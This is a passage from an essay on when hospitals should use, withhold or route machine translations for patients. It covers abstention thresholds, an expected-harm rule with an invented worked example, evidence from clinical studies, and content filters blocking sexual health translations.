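|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 32% (9 of 28) |
| 4 with the lowest label | 86% | 29% (7 of 24) |
| 14 with the two lowest labels | 50% | 14% (2 of 14) |
| All 28 | 0% | No translations delivered |

Plotting risk against coverage for these points gives a risk-coverage curve. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) explains that the area under this curve summarises performance across all thresholds, and a smaller area is better. A useless detector would give a flat line at 32%, because it would withhold good and bad sentences at the same rate. A perfect one would withhold only the nine harmful sentences and reach zero risk at 68% coverage.

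Even a perfect detector must withhold many translations when a system is often wrong. *Certified Against Which Oracle?* (2026) reports a result by Kotte for systems whose error rate μ is above the target α. A method that makes no assumptions about the data must withhold at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its answers, because the most efficient way to reach the target is to withhold only wrong ones. In Feinberg's test of spoken passages, Google Translate made clinically significant errors in 33.3%, so cutting that to 5% would mean withholding at least 30% of them. In the Seattle study, 92% of the Somali sections had errors that could affect care, and reaching 5% would mean withholding at least 92% of them. Real detectors need to withhold more. A perfect detector would have matched the 14% risk in the table by withholding 6 Chinese sentences instead of 14.

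Existing translation systems mostly pass a doubtful sentence to another model instead of refusing to translate it. In *Translate Smart, not Hard* (2025), Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues had a small model translate everything, scored the output with CometKiwi and sent the lowest-scoring sentences to a model ten times larger. In human ratings of translations into Spanish and Japanese, the combined system did about as well as the large model alone, while using the large model for only 30% to 50% of the text. Choosing which sentences to send by the small model's own word probabilities worked about as well as choosing at random.

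Farinhas and colleagues found a fixed threshold hard to set, so they ranked a whole batch and passed a set share of it to a larger model. A hospital could do the same with a day's discharge sheets, but not with a sentence a patient is waiting to hear. The larger model was better on average, but by an automatic score it beat the small one on only 43% of individual texts.

There is little evidence on translation systems that learn when to refuse. *Failure-Aware Long-Form Translation* (2026) describes a system with fixed rules for retrying a failed translation and falling back to another model. Its developers did not train or test a system that learns when to accept, retry or abstain.

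Refusing low-confidence output can also exclude whole languages. *One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (2026) tested the model GPT-6 Luna on deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Raising the confidence threshold could reduce the error rate to 10% in only 2 of 15 languages, including English, where the model still answered 60% of the questions. In the other 13, no threshold was strict enough, so a product with a 90% accuracy requirement would have had to refuse every question. The task was not translation, but a hospital that demands the same reliability in every language could also end up refusing some languages entirely.

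### A rule for sending a doubtful translation

A risk-coverage curve leaves out the patients whose messages the system withheld. By its measure, software that translated nothing would never harm anyone. A decision about a particular message has to count the harm of silence as well. *The ACUTE Protocol* (2026) bases a model's choice to answer or abstain on how good or bad each outcome would be, and a clinic can do something similar. It should send the doubtful translation if

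*p* × *H* < *W*

Here *p* is the chance that the translation contains a harmful error. *H* is the average harm such an error would do, allowing for the chance that someone catches it in time. *W* is the expected harm of the best alternative, whether that is waiting for an interpreter or saying nothing.

The rule makes several assumptions:

- The hospital has measured *p* for this language and this kind of message.
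- Someone can put *H* and *W* on one scale, which may mean comparing a bleed with a two-hour wait.
- A correct translation does no harm, and an error that someone catches in time costs almost nothing.
- An injury caused by the hospital's wrong words is as bad as one caused by its silence. A clinician who disagrees could ask for a wider margin, such as sending only if *p* × *H* is less than half of *W*.

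A nurse can't estimate these numbers at the bedside, so the hospital should work them out in advance for each kind of message.

The table compares two cases, with harm measured from 0 to 100, where 100 is death. All its numbers are invented. In the first case, a patient arrives with chest pain and the doctor needs to know when it began, because that affects which treatments are possible. An interpreter can join in 20 minutes. In the second, a patient is going home on a new, lower dose of an anticoagulant, a drug that prevents blood clots but can cause serious bleeding if she takes too much. A phone interpreter can go over the dose with her in two hours.

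| | "When did the pain start?" | New anticoagulant dose |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a harmful error | 20% | 5% |
| Chance that nobody catches it in time | 10% | 90% |
| Harm if nobody catches it | 50 | 40 |
| Expected harm of sending | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Expected harm of waiting | 3.0 | 0.5 |
| Better choice | Ask now | Wait |

The doctor should ask now, even though the software is four times as likely to make a harmful error in the question as in the dose. With the 33.3% that Feinberg and colleagues measured in place of the invented 20%, the expected harm rises to 1.7, still less than the harm of waiting. They measured long passages, so the rate for a five-word question is probably lower.

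The question is safer to translate because the doctor can correct a mistake. If the answer makes no sense, the doctor can ask again in other words or have the patient point to a clock face, which also avoids translating the reply. The interpreter can confirm the time 20 minutes later. But nobody is watching when the second patient takes her tablets at home, and she may repeat a wrong dose every day until her next blood test. With these figures, sending the translation is better than waiting only if the software makes fewer than one harmful error in about 70 dose instructions.

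The result also depends on which alternatives the hospital counts, because leaving out safer ones would make almost any translation look acceptable. Suppose no interpreter is available until Monday and the only other choice is an English sheet, which leaves a 30% chance that she stays on the old dose. With the same harm of 40, the expected harm of not translating is 12, and the doubtful translation looks much better. But the ward could also keep her overnight and give her the tablets itself, or count out the new dose in front of her.

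### Any help, or none?

The case for sending imperfect translations depends on what patients would otherwise get. Emergency department recordings by Flores and colleagues suggest that relying on a relative to interpret may lead to as many dangerous errors as having no interpreter. Kokorelias and colleagues report that clinicians worry about errors and lost nuance in AI interpreting, but that even imperfect AI interpreting often reassures patients, which is only good for them if the translation is right.

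NCIHC (2025) warned that AI interpreting can look like a "quick fix" when no interpreter is available for a language or at a certain hour, but that AI can't yet match a qualified interpreter's cultural understanding and ethical judgement. That is a good reason to keep looking for an interpreter, but it leaves open what to do for the patient in the meantime.

A more direct objection is that a fluent but wrong instruction can be worse than one the patient knows she can't read. If her sheet is in English, she may phone the ward or find someone to read it, but if she has a fluent translation that gives the wrong dose, she has no reason to do either. This objection is strongest for instructions she will follow alone and much weaker for questions in an emergency room.

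Most studies compare software with professionals, so they can't show whether it is better than nothing. *Overcoming Language Barriers in Paramedic Care With an App* (Müller, Schröder and Noack, 2023) did compare a translation tool with no tool, in German ambulances. The app gave paramedics 600 phrases that professional interpreters had translated and recorded in 18 languages. Paramedics called communication "very difficult" with 27.7% of the 112 patients they treated without the app, and with none of the patients for whom they used it. Average ratings of communication were also 0.7 points out of 5 better with the app.

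That is encouraging, but only 22 patients were in the app group, and the researchers did not assign them at random. In eight cases the paramedics did not use the app because the patient needed immediate treatment or transport. The paramedics also rated the conversations themselves, and the amount of information they obtained did not improve significantly. Since the phrases were professional translations, the study is better evidence for using approved phrases than for machine translation.

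*Translation approaches to support systemic anti-cancer therapy consent* (Hibbs, Nizam and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised study of machine translation in London. The study asked healthy speakers of Bengali or Sylheti to imagine helping a friend with myeloma, a blood cancer. Each read a booklet translated by either Google Translate or a professional. The Google version had 11 errors that changed the meaning and the professional one had 1. For instance, where the English said the medicine would help kill myeloma cells, the Google version told the patient to kill them.

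Even so, both groups understood similarly little. Only 16.4% of those with the machine translation and 15% of those with the professional one correctly answered both questions, on the main goal of the treatment and on whether it could cure the disease. With so few correct answers, the study could have missed a sizeable difference. It also had no group without a translation.

In the second part, 91 of the volunteers had a mock consent discussion with a doctor and a professional interpreter. Of those given a bilingual consent form, 60% understood that the treatment was not a cure, compared with 34.8% of those given the form in English only. Text in the patient's language helped even with an interpreter in the room. But professionals had translated the form, so a machine translation with serious errors might not help as much.

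Wider reviews don't fill the gap. *Usability of technological tools to overcome language barriers in healthcare* (Kreienbrinck, Hanft-Robert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 16 publications on translation apps used directly between patients and staff. Thirteen assessed usability, through surveys, observation or data from the app. The review found that such tools can help with communication and diagnosis, but that no binding standards exist for judging them. A trial that compared machine translation with no translation and followed patients after they went home would be much more useful, though a hospital could ethically run one only where it had no interpreter to offer.

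### Refusals that have nothing to do with quality

A content filter can block a good translation. In the four-model study by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, filters blocked 2 of Kimi K2's 176 attempts, while the other three models completed all 528 of theirs. A filter reacts to the topic and not to doubt about the translation, so it leaves some messages untranslated without reducing the risk of mistranslation.

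The study probably understates the problem for sexual and reproductive health. Its documents included leaflets on cervical and prostate cancer and on the vaccine against HPV, a sexually transmitted virus, but nothing on contraception, abortion or sexual assault. The documents were also formal. A nurse in a sexual health clinic may need to ask whether a condom broke or explain how to insert a vaginal tablet, and a filter may treat such plain wording as obscene.

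Refusing to translate can do particular harm in conversations about reproductive health. A patient who has just described an embarrassing symptom may take the software's silence as a judgement on her, and she may not want a relative to interpret instead. Some treatments, such as emergency contraception, also work only if taken within days. But Lopez Vera warns that translation errors can distort these conversations and undermine consent. A hospital may therefore have good reason to reserve them for human interpreters, provided that it supplies one, which a filter that only blocks translation does not do.

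Before buying a product, a hospital should run several hundred real questions and instructions about sexual health through it in each language, count the refusals, and ask the vendor to adjust or remove any filter that caused them. During a visit, the software should treat a blocked translation as a technical failure and try another approved model or call an interpreter. The patient should hear that the computer has a problem, so she doesn't think she said something wrong.

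### What to do when nobody can be reached

Some hospitals will still have no interpreter to call. Haynes reports that Contra Costa Health in California has treated emergency and maternity patients whose languages neither its 11 staff interpreters nor an outside vendor could cover. The county normally requires a human to check anything sent to patients, but in emergencies when no interpreter is available, it gives clinicians limited discretion to share test results or treatment instructions.

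An AI interpreter in that position should do at least the following:

1. Keep trying to reach a person, including through other vendors and relay interpreters, while the staff carry on.
2. Use phrases that professionals have already translated wherever one fits.
3. Limit anything it translates itself to short messages that staff can check, with one fact in each and an answer that the patient can give by nodding, pointing or showing a number on her fingers.
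4. Tell the patient, in a recorded professional translation, that no interpreter is available and that the computer may make mistakes.
5. Save the original and the translation of every message, and book a call with an interpreter before the patient leaves.

Approved phrases work best if the software puts the urgent ones first. In a test by Spechbach and colleagues, doctors using BabelDr, a phrase tool from Geneva, took a median of about 14 minutes to diagnose a bladder infection and 17 minutes to diagnose kidney stone pain. That would be too long for a patient with chest pain, so the first screen for chest pain should hold the few questions that change immediate treatment. In *Evaluating the Usefulness of Translation Technologies for Emergency Response Communication*, emergency crews and patients preferred a tool with fixed questions to Google Translate, but they also wanted to be able to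 say things the tool didn't include.

If the patient on the new anticoagulant dose can't stay overnight, the nurse can play the approved phrase "Take this many tablets each evening", put the right number of tablets in her hand and ask her to count out tomorrow's dose. The nurse can also write the number on the box in digits. If the patient agrees, the nurse should remove any tablets left over from the old dose so that she can't take both. An interpreter should phone her the next morning, before her next dose, and ask how many tablets she took.
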